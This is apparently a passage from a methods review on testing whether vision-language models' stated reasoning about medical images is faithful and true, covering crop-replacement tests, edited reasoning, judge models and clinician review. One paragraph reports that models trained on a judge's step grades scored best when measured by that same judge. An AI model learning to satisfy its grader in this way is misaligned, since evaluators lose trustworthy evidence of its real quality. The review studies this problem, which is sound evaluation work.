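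The evidence that the new model *uses* its crops is weaker. Moving the region lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, a statistically significant loss (p = 0.0156) that fits 7 right answers turning wrong and none turning right. On the other 184 questions, moving the region didn't change whether the model was right. DeepEyes had nearly as many changed outcomes (6), but all of the new model's changes were in the same direction, which suggests that its crops are more consistently helpful.

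Two other interventions gave similar but non-significant results. Replacing the crops with random noise lowered the new model's accuracy by 3.14 points (p = 0.07), and masking the target object lowered it by 2.62 points (p = 0.125). The model also became more sensitive to errors in its text, which lowered its accuracy by 17.8 points. So the revised reward clearly produced better crops and probably made the model rely on them somewhat more, but the text still affected its answers much more in these tests.

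*Faithful-MR1* trains a model more directly to use the evidence. It masks the relevant image region and finds the words in the response whose probabilities change. It then rewards correct responses in which the model attends more to the image at those words than at others. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. However, attention is only an indirect sign that the model uses the evidence, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the written reasoning is more faithful.

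### When the evidence remains available elsewhere

Removing one piece of evidence may not change the answer, because the model can get the same information from another source. For zooming models, the obvious source is the original image, which remains available after the crop changes. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, found that DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V* Bench both with and without its zoom tool, so a bad crop was unlikely to lower its score much.

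The same paper shows how an average can obscure the cases where a crop matters. Wang and colleagues measured how much more a model favoured the correct option after a real crop than after a random one, with identical text beforehand. Preference was scored from −1 to 1, and the average gain for Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.20. In 64% of its zooms, the model already strongly favoured the correct option and the crop added almost nothing, so an evaluator who looked only at these cases would conclude that the model ignores its crops. The average gain from its other crops was 0.55.

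The text can also preserve what the original region showed. If the model is given the real crop and generates "the cart is green", that sentence remains after the crop is replaced, so the model can answer correctly without using the new crop. Liu and colleagues hold the text fixed when they move the region, which may partly explain why the effect they find is small.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing each crop as soon as the model requested it, so that everything the model wrote next followed from the wrong crop. This had a huge effect on some models:

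| Model | V* Bench accuracy, real crops | Random crops | Random crops, with a forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's 61-point loss came from questions it never answered, rather than directly from missing evidence. The model often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another, until it reached the limit of 12 requests. When Wang and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, the loss shrank to 18 points, and some of that may be due to confusion caused by the long series of irrelevant crops.

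More generally, a model may respond to the strangeness of an unnatural input rather than to the missing evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with plain black crops but 30.4% with random ones, apparently because it could treat a black crop as a technical fault and go back to the original image. Two ways of removing the same evidence can therefore give very different impressions of how much a model relies on it.

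The text a model writes before it receives a crop may sometimes be enough for it to answer correctly. A request to "crop the lower-left region to inspect the helmet" already specifies where to look and what to look for. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained a model to write such requests but gave it a short message in place of each crop. It scored 78.0% on V* Bench, compared with 78.5% for a model trained in the same way with real crops. Because the first model never received crops during training, their absence in the test wasn't an unfamiliar condition that could lower its score.

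Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the text of the request. Their results do show that crops weren't necessary for this accuracy, but the original model scored 80.6% on V* Bench by answering directly, without zooming. Neither kind of training improved on that score, so the benchmark is a poor test of what causes an improvement. Success without crops also doesn't prove that a model trained with them ignores them.

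Medical reasoning often contains redundant evidence. If the model mentions both a widened temporal horn and a shrunken hippocampus, it may still answer "mild dementia" after an evaluator removes either one, even though both findings contributed to the answer. So the evaluator should also remove them together.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues tested closed-source models on text-only medical questions by removing one reasoning step at a time from the models' output. A review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), reports that removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps, and improved answers about as often as it harmed them. The review presents this as a sign that the models wrote the reasoning to fit answers they had already reached. That is plausible, but the result would be similar if the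 reasoning made the same point several times.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the image, asks the model for a new answer and explanation, and allows for redundant evidence when scoring them. A model can keep its original answer and still get full marks if enough evidence for that answer remains and the new explanation relies on it. In the MRI example, a model given an edited slice with a normal horn could still get full marks for answering "mild dementia" if it cited the hippocampus and no longer mentioned widening.

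### Changing a finding in medical reasoning

Bhowal and colleagues ran the medical test most like changing the sentence about the temporal horn. They tested LLaVA-Med and the four-billion-parameter MedGemma on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, such as whether a finding was present or how severe it was, and stated which answer the edited reasoning implied. The main results cover closed questions, most of which have yes/no answers.

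They gave the model each edit in two ways. In one, they put the edited reasoning in the prompt as "Evidence" and told the model to rely only on that. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally be and had the model continue from there.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the implied answer, edit in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Gave the implied answer, edit in its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
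| Changed its answer after harmless rewording in the prompt | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Changed its answer after harmless rewording in its own reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The low rates for harmless rewording show that the models responded to the changed finding and not just to different words. But LLaVA-Med's answers would seem to depend on its reasoning under one method and not under the other. Placing the edit in the model's own reasoning is the better test, because that is where its real reasoning appears. Labelling the edited text "your own earlier finding" in the prompt didn't have the same effect, as LLaVA-Med then gave the implied answer only 16% of the time.

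These results also show that a small drop in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. With the edits in the prompt, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 5.9 points, from 57.9% to 52.0%, but 86 right answers became wrong and 59 wrong answers became right, together 32% of the questions.

The models followed some kinds of edit much more often than others. When the edits were made to the models' own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of changes to whether a finding was present but only 17% of changes to which side of the body it was on. MedGemma followed 74% and 47%. The figures for side come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they are worrying because a doctor would expect an answer about the left kidney to depend on the reasoning about the left kidney.

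Bhowal and colleagues infer that both models use their stated reasoning on most of the questions. Their evidence doesn't show that the original reasoning was faithful, because a model that follows an edited sentence may still have reached its first answer without relying on the reasoning it stated.

The model may have reached its original answer from the image, written a sentence to match, and then followed the edited sentence because it came just before the new answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* also warns that a changed output doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

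The reasoning was also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One of LLaVA-Med's explanations was "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence states the answer, so reversing it mainly tests whether the model contradicts itself. Grading dementia from a wide temporal horn requires an inference, so the rates could be quite different for that task.

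The image still had some influence. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced it with a grey rectangle, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed after an edit in the prompt rose from 56% to 68%, presumably because the real image had kept some answers from following a false finding. A model that accepted every edit would score perfectly on this test, but its answers would also repeat any mistake in its reasoning.

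Both models are small and at least a year old, and newer closed models are harder to test. Wang and colleagues used only open models because outsiders can't replace the crops that closed models such as o3 receive while reasoning. Evaluators can still change the original image or the question, but this doesn't isolate the effect of a particular reasoning step.

Changing the question can reveal influences that the reasoning leaves out. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) added cues to questions about chest X-rays, including a fake radiologist's opinion, and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. Across six models, cues in the text affected the explanations more than cues in the image did. If a model changes its diagnosis to match the fake opinion but mentions only the lungs,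 its explanation is incomplete, even if the lungs also affected the answer.

### Depending on the wrong region

A model can depend heavily on a region that has no clinical value. Suppose most of the dementia scans in its training data came from one hospital, which prints a small label in the corner of each slice. Covering the label might change the answer from "mild dementia" to "no dementia". This test would correctly show that the answer depends on the label, even though the label is not evidence of dementia.

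A model can therefore rely on a different region than an expert does. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) accounts for this when building its test set. It edits the image inside boxes that experts drew around findings on chest X-rays, and keeps only the cases where the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer. This selection is sensible for testing methods that try to locate the model's evidence. But the resulting test set can't show how often models rely on the expert's region, because it excludes the cases where they don't.

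An evaluator can measure that by masking the expert's region in every case and comparing the result with a random mask of the same size. The random mask is an important control because any black patch could lower accuracy by making the scan look abnormal. *MedLVR* (2026) ran this test on several versions of a medical model. Masking the expert's region lowered accuracy more than the random mask did in every version, and the selective loss for the most affected version was 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 14.8).

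Another approach is to cover each part of the image in turn, without starting from the expert's box or the model's. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) did this with small patches of chest X-rays and recorded which ones changed the model's prediction. The study used the resulting maps to check heat maps, but an evaluator could also compare them with the boxes a model draws. If covering the left temporal horn changes the grade and covering other areas doesn't, the model probably relies on the horn. It could still have mistaken a normal horn for a wide one, so someone also has to check the sentence against the slice.

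## Checking each reasoning step against the image

To check the sentence about the temporal horn, someone has to look at the slice. The same applies to every other claim the model makes about the image. The usual procedure has four parts:

1. Split the reasoning into steps, usually one per sentence.
2. Separate the steps that describe the image from those that draw an inference.
3. Grade each description as true or false by looking at the image.
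4. Divide the number of false descriptions by the total number of descriptions.

Suppose a slice shows a slightly wide left temporal horn and a slightly shrunken left hippocampus, and the patient has mild dementia. The model writes four steps and then answers "mild dementia":

| Step | Type | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The slice shows both temporal lobes." | image claim | true |
| 2. "The left temporal horn is mildly widened." | image claim | true |
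| 3. "The left hippocampus is a normal size." | image claim | false |
| 4. "The widening suggests early loss of tissue, which fits mild dementia." | inference | not graded |

One of the three image claims is false, so the error rate is 33% even though the answer is right. The total excludes inferences because a model could otherwise lower its error rate by writing more of them. Inferences need a separate check. For example, a normal hippocampus would be evidence against the tissue loss inferred in step 4.

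The error rate also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. If step 3 were "The left hippocampus is visible and a normal size", it could count as one false claim, for an error rate of 33%, or as one true claim and one false claim, for an error rate of 25%.

### Using a judge model that sees the image

In December 2025, Uppaal and colleagues automated this procedure with a judge model. The judge receives the image, the question and the reasoning. It first describes the image, then labels each sentence of the reasoning as perception or reasoning, and marks whether each perception sentence matches the image. The method needs no extra training.

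To see whether judges could do this reliably, they took 300 questions with pictures, 100 each from collections of college-level, school science and mathematics questions. ThinkLite-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, wrote the reasoning. Two of the paper's authors counted the perception steps in each chain and how many were false. The chains averaged 5.7 steps. One annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per chain and the other 3.4. Both counted an average of 0.6 false ones, so nearly one perception step in five was wrong.

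| Judge | Agreement on the number of perception steps | Agreement on the number of false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

These are intraclass correlations, where 1 means identical ratings. Uppaal and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. The better judges could easily distinguish a description from an inference, but were less reliable at judging whether the description was true.

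Even 0.69 may overstate how well the best judge finds errors, because it measures agreement on the number of false steps in each chain. If an annotator marks step 2 as false and the judge marks step 3, both counts are one, which is perfect agreement. The figure also varies by subject, from 0.82 on the college-level questions to 0.56 on school science. None of the three collections is devoted to medical scans, so agreement on brain MRI could be quite different. Newer judges may do better, but they would also need to be tested.

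### False steps and wrong answers

Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak link between true steps and right answers. They also tried correcting the false steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first false perception step, and the original model gets up to three attempts to rewrite that sentence. The model then continues from the corrected text, repeating the process until the reasoning is complete. The table shows the results for four small models on MMVP, a set of 300 questions that test perception.

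| Model | False perception steps, before and after | Answer accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8%, 2.3% | 50.7%, 47.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4%, 1.7% | 35.0%, 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2%, 1.4% | 41.3%, 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9%, 3.1% | 30.7%, 37.3% |

Before correction, OpenVLThinker had both the highest rate of false steps and the most correct answers of the four models, while MM-Eureka had the lowest rate and the fewest correct answers. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether the steps are true.

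Correction reduced false steps in every model, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. A change of 3 to 5 points on 300 questions is only 9 to 14 answers. The best evidence that correction improves accuracy comes from HallusionBench, a set of 1,000 questions, where ThinkLite-VL's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%.

That gain may not come entirely from truer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a much stronger model than ThinkLite-VL, and telling a weak model which of its sentences is wrong can reveal the answer. If the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat, rejecting "She is not wearing a hat" reveals that she is. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B checked the steps instead, false steps on MMVP fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%.

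Of the 5,532 steps sent back for rewriting, 2,217 (40%) still failed the check after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe the image correctly.

### Findings the model leaves out

A score that checks only what the model wrote can't detect omissions. If the model deleted its false sentence about the hippocampus, its error rate would fall from 33% to 0%, even though it still wouldn't mention the shrinkage. A model that wrote only "The slice shows both temporal lobes" would also have an error rate of 0%.

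To detect omissions, the evaluator needs a list of what the reasoning should cover. Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedReason*, built such lists for OpenMedReason-Bench, a set of 1,500 questions about images from biomedical publications. GPT-5-mini turns a reference rationale for each question into a checklist of visual findings, medical facts and inferences. It then gives a model's reasoning two scores for each category:

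- **Presence** measures how much of the checklist the reasoning covers. An item gets 2 points for a clear mention, 1 for a vague one and 0 for none, and the total is divided by the maximum possible.
- **Correctness** is the share of the mentioned items that the reasoning states correctly.

Suppose the checklist for the MRI slice has three visual findings: the wide left horn, the shrunken left hippocampus and widened grooves on the brain's surface. The model clearly mentions the first two but gets the hippocampus wrong. Its presence score is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 and its correctness is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Their product, which goes into the benchmark's overall score, is 0.33. If the model deletes the sentence about the hippocampus, presence falls to 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 and correctness rises to 1, so the product is still 0.33.

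The overall score therefore treats a clear false statement as no worse than silence. A doctor might well disagree, since a false report that the hippocampus is normal could be more harmful than no report. This is a good reason to publish presence and correctness separately, as Baghbanzadeh and colleagues do. Their results for visual findings, out of 100, include these:

| Model | Presence | Correctness |
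|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.9 | 91.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on OpenMedReason | 74.3 | 87.8 |

All five models lost more points for omitting findings than for stating false ones. Gemini-3-Flash left out or only hinted at a substantial part of the expected evidence, which its high correctness score of 91.2 does not reflect. As in S-Chain, the trained model's high score may partly reflect imitation, because its training rationales came from the same process as the benchmark's references.

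If a model invents a tumour, its score on a checklist of expected findings doesn't fall, because no item on the list covers the tumour. A score based only on what the model wrote has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't fall when the model leaves out a finding. An evaluator therefore needs to check both every claim the model makes and every finding it should have made.

*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both directions by comparing texts. Its 1,079 medical questions come with reference steps for the type of examination, the key visual features, the conclusion and any further analysis. The benchmark calculates precision and recall by counting matches between the model's steps and the reference steps. GPT-5 had slightly higher precision than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64% against 62%) but much lower recall (48% against 70%), because it often skipped the intermediate steps even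 when asked for them.

GPT-4o grades the reasoning steps in M3CoTBench. The published grading prompts contain only text: the question, the model's reasoning, the correct answer and the reference steps. M3CoTBench is therefore closer to the finding-by-finding scores for radiology reports than to a check against the image.

### Errors that spread

One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows how a false description can affect the reasoning that follows. The input is a microscope image of a white blood cell with a two-lobed nucleus and pinkish-orange granules, which make it an eosinophil. Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B wrote that the nucleus was round and that there were no granules, then reasoned sensibly from those false observations that the cell was a lymphocyte. When asked for a direct answer, it correctly answered that the cell was not a lymphocyte.

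Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked for this pattern in four models on open questions from three medical benchmarks. GPT-5-mini graded each sentence as valid if it agreed with a reference rationale or helped to reach the correct answer. The researchers recorded the failure point, which is the position of the first invalid step as a fraction of all the steps, so it is 0.2 if step 2 of 10 is the first to fail.

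Answers were wrong more often when the first failed step came earlier, and when the answer was wrong, more of the later steps also failed. Jung and colleagues conclude that early errors trigger the later ones. This is plausible, but part of the link comes from their grading rule, which can count a step as valid because it leads towards the correct answer. Reasoning that heads towards a wrong answer will therefore tend to fail. A difficult image could also cause both the early error and the wrong answer. Correcting the early step and letting the model continue is a more direct test, which gave mixed results in experiments by Uppaal and colleagues.

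Under this rule, "valid" doesn't mean "true of the image" either, since a sentence can pass just for naming the correct answer.

### Who did the grading

| Evaluation | Judge | What the judge compares the steps with | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | the image | two of the authors, 300 chains, 0.69 on counts of false steps |
| Baghbanzadeh and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | a checklist, with visual claims judged against the image | a second judge model |
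| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | expert-reviewed reference steps | none |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | a reference rationale and the correct answer | one medical student, 355 steps, 84.8% agreement |

None of these checks measures how well a judge's step grades agree with those of practising clinicians. An internist reviewed 100 OpenMedReason-Bench questions and confirmed every answer and reference rationale. This is evidence of the benchmark's quality, but not of how well GPT-5-mini grades other models.

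The medical student's check comes closest. Because some agreement happens by chance, Jung and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa of 0.709 implies a chance agreement of about 48%, so the judge agreed with the student much more often than chance would predict. But they disagreed on about 54 of the 355 steps, or one in seven, and with only one human grader there's no way to tell who was usually right.

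Expert-written steps can make grading easier. *Step-CoT* (2026) provides them for more than 10,000 real clinical cases, with 70,000 question-and-answer pairs that follow the order of a diagnostic workup. An evaluator could compare a model's answer at each stage with the expert's instead of having a judge interpret free text. But the model would then follow the dataset's sequence, which may differ from how it reasons on its own.

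*Med-CMR* (2025) doesn't split the reasoning into steps. It grades each whole response on four qualities, with weights of 4 each for visual accuracy and answer correctness, and 1 each for consistency and coherence. A response that scores 0 on visual accuracy and full marks on the rest would still get 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. Reporting the visual score separately would reveal the problem, but wouldn't identify the false sentence.

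### How judges go wrong

Uppaal and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a detector of false steps, using Claude 4 Sonnet's labels as the correct answers. The detector's F1 score for false steps was 97.8%, although neither model agreed nearly as well with people. These measures aren't directly comparable, but two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes. Claude 4 Sonnet also graded the corrections that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had guided, so some of the measured fall in false steps could come from errors that both models miss.

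A model can also learn to satisfy a particular judge. Jung and colleagues trained models with GPT-5-mini's step grades as part of the reward, which reduced the share of first failures that came early in the reasoning. The drop was largest when measured with GPT-5-mini itself, at 45 points (from 58.6% to 13.4%), but it was still 38 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 33 with GPT-5.4.

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues rescored four models with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The ranking stayed the same and no overall score changed by more than 4.3 points. This is reassuring about the grading, but both judges used checklists GPT-5-mini had written, so rescoring couldn't reveal any finding the checklists had left out.

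Wu and colleagues argue that poor perception of medical images is a main reason why step-by-step reasoning fails in medicine. A judge model may have the same weakness. If it can't distinguish a slightly wide temporal horn from a normal one, its verdict on a reasoning step about the horn is a guess. Giving the judge an expert's description of the image would help, but the check would then have the same weaknesses as comparison with a reference text.

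**Sensitivity to the prompt.** Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with the annotators on false steps was 0.66 with a basic prompt, 0.69 when it described the image first, and 0.65 when it also had to justify each label. On the school science questions, the same three prompts gave 0.48, 0.56 and 0.51. With only 100 chains per subject, some of this variation may be due to chance, but researchers should still publish their prompt and keep it fixed when comparing models.

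**Fluent wording.** A judge might also accept a false claim because it sounds like a radiologist's report. An evaluator can test for this by writing each claim in both plain and polished language, without changing the findings, and checking whether the grades differ. The test should include false claims, because a judge that grades true claims correctly could still be too lenient with well-written false ones.

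Even a fairly good judge can produce many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about images, of which 100 are false. A judge that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will flag 125 claims, 80 false and 45 true. The measured error rate will be 12.5% instead of 10%, and more than a third of the flags will be wrong.

### When clinicians should review the steps

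Clinicians should check a judge's scores before anyone treats them as evidence of clinical quality, and again if the judge, the prompt or the type of scan changes. Their review also matters when two models' scores differ by less than the judge's likely error. If the reasoning will inform a real patient's care, a clinician has to check the relevant claims about that patient, because a low average error rate doesn't show that those claims are true.

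Reviewing only the flagged claims would never reveal what the judge missed. In the example with 1,000 claims, clinicians could review random samples from both groups:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Reviewed | Found false | Estimated false claims in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 125 | 50 | 32 | 125 × 0.64 = 80 |
| True | 875 | 100 | 2 | 875 × 0.02 = 17.5 |

The estimated error rate is 97.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 9.8%, which is closer to the truth than the judge's 12.5%. But this estimate is very uncertain because it relies on just two errors found in 100 of the claims that passed. A 95% interval for the error rate among all the claims that passed runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or from 2 to 62 missed errors, so it would be worth reviewing more of those claims.

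The sample should include right answers as well as wrong ones, since answer accuracy doesn't reveal false steps when the final answer is right. It should also cover many patients, not just many slices. Clinicians can review extra cases where two judges disagree, where a claim names a side of the body, or where a mistake could change treatment. These extra cases need a lower weight in the overall estimate, or they will distort it.

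Reviewers should grade the claims without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's final answer, since either could influence them. At least two reviewers should grade some of the same claims independently, because how often they agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. They should also note important findings the model left out, since these won't appear in a sample of its claims.

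### True steps that the model didn't use

A reasoning step can be true without affecting the answer or even coming from the image. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues replaced every image in their benchmark with a blank one and had the models answer again. Gemini-3-Flash's combined score for visual findings fell by 48%, from 64.6 to about 34, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 61.9 to about 32. The models still got credit for describing images they couldn't see, presumably because the question and the answer options made some findings easy to guess.

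In the MRI example, the model could have guessed "The left temporal horn is mildly widened" from what usually accompanies a question about dementia. A clinician would still be right to grade the sentence as true of the slice. The only way to test whether the answer depended on the horn or the sentence is to change the horn in the image or the sentence in the reasoning.
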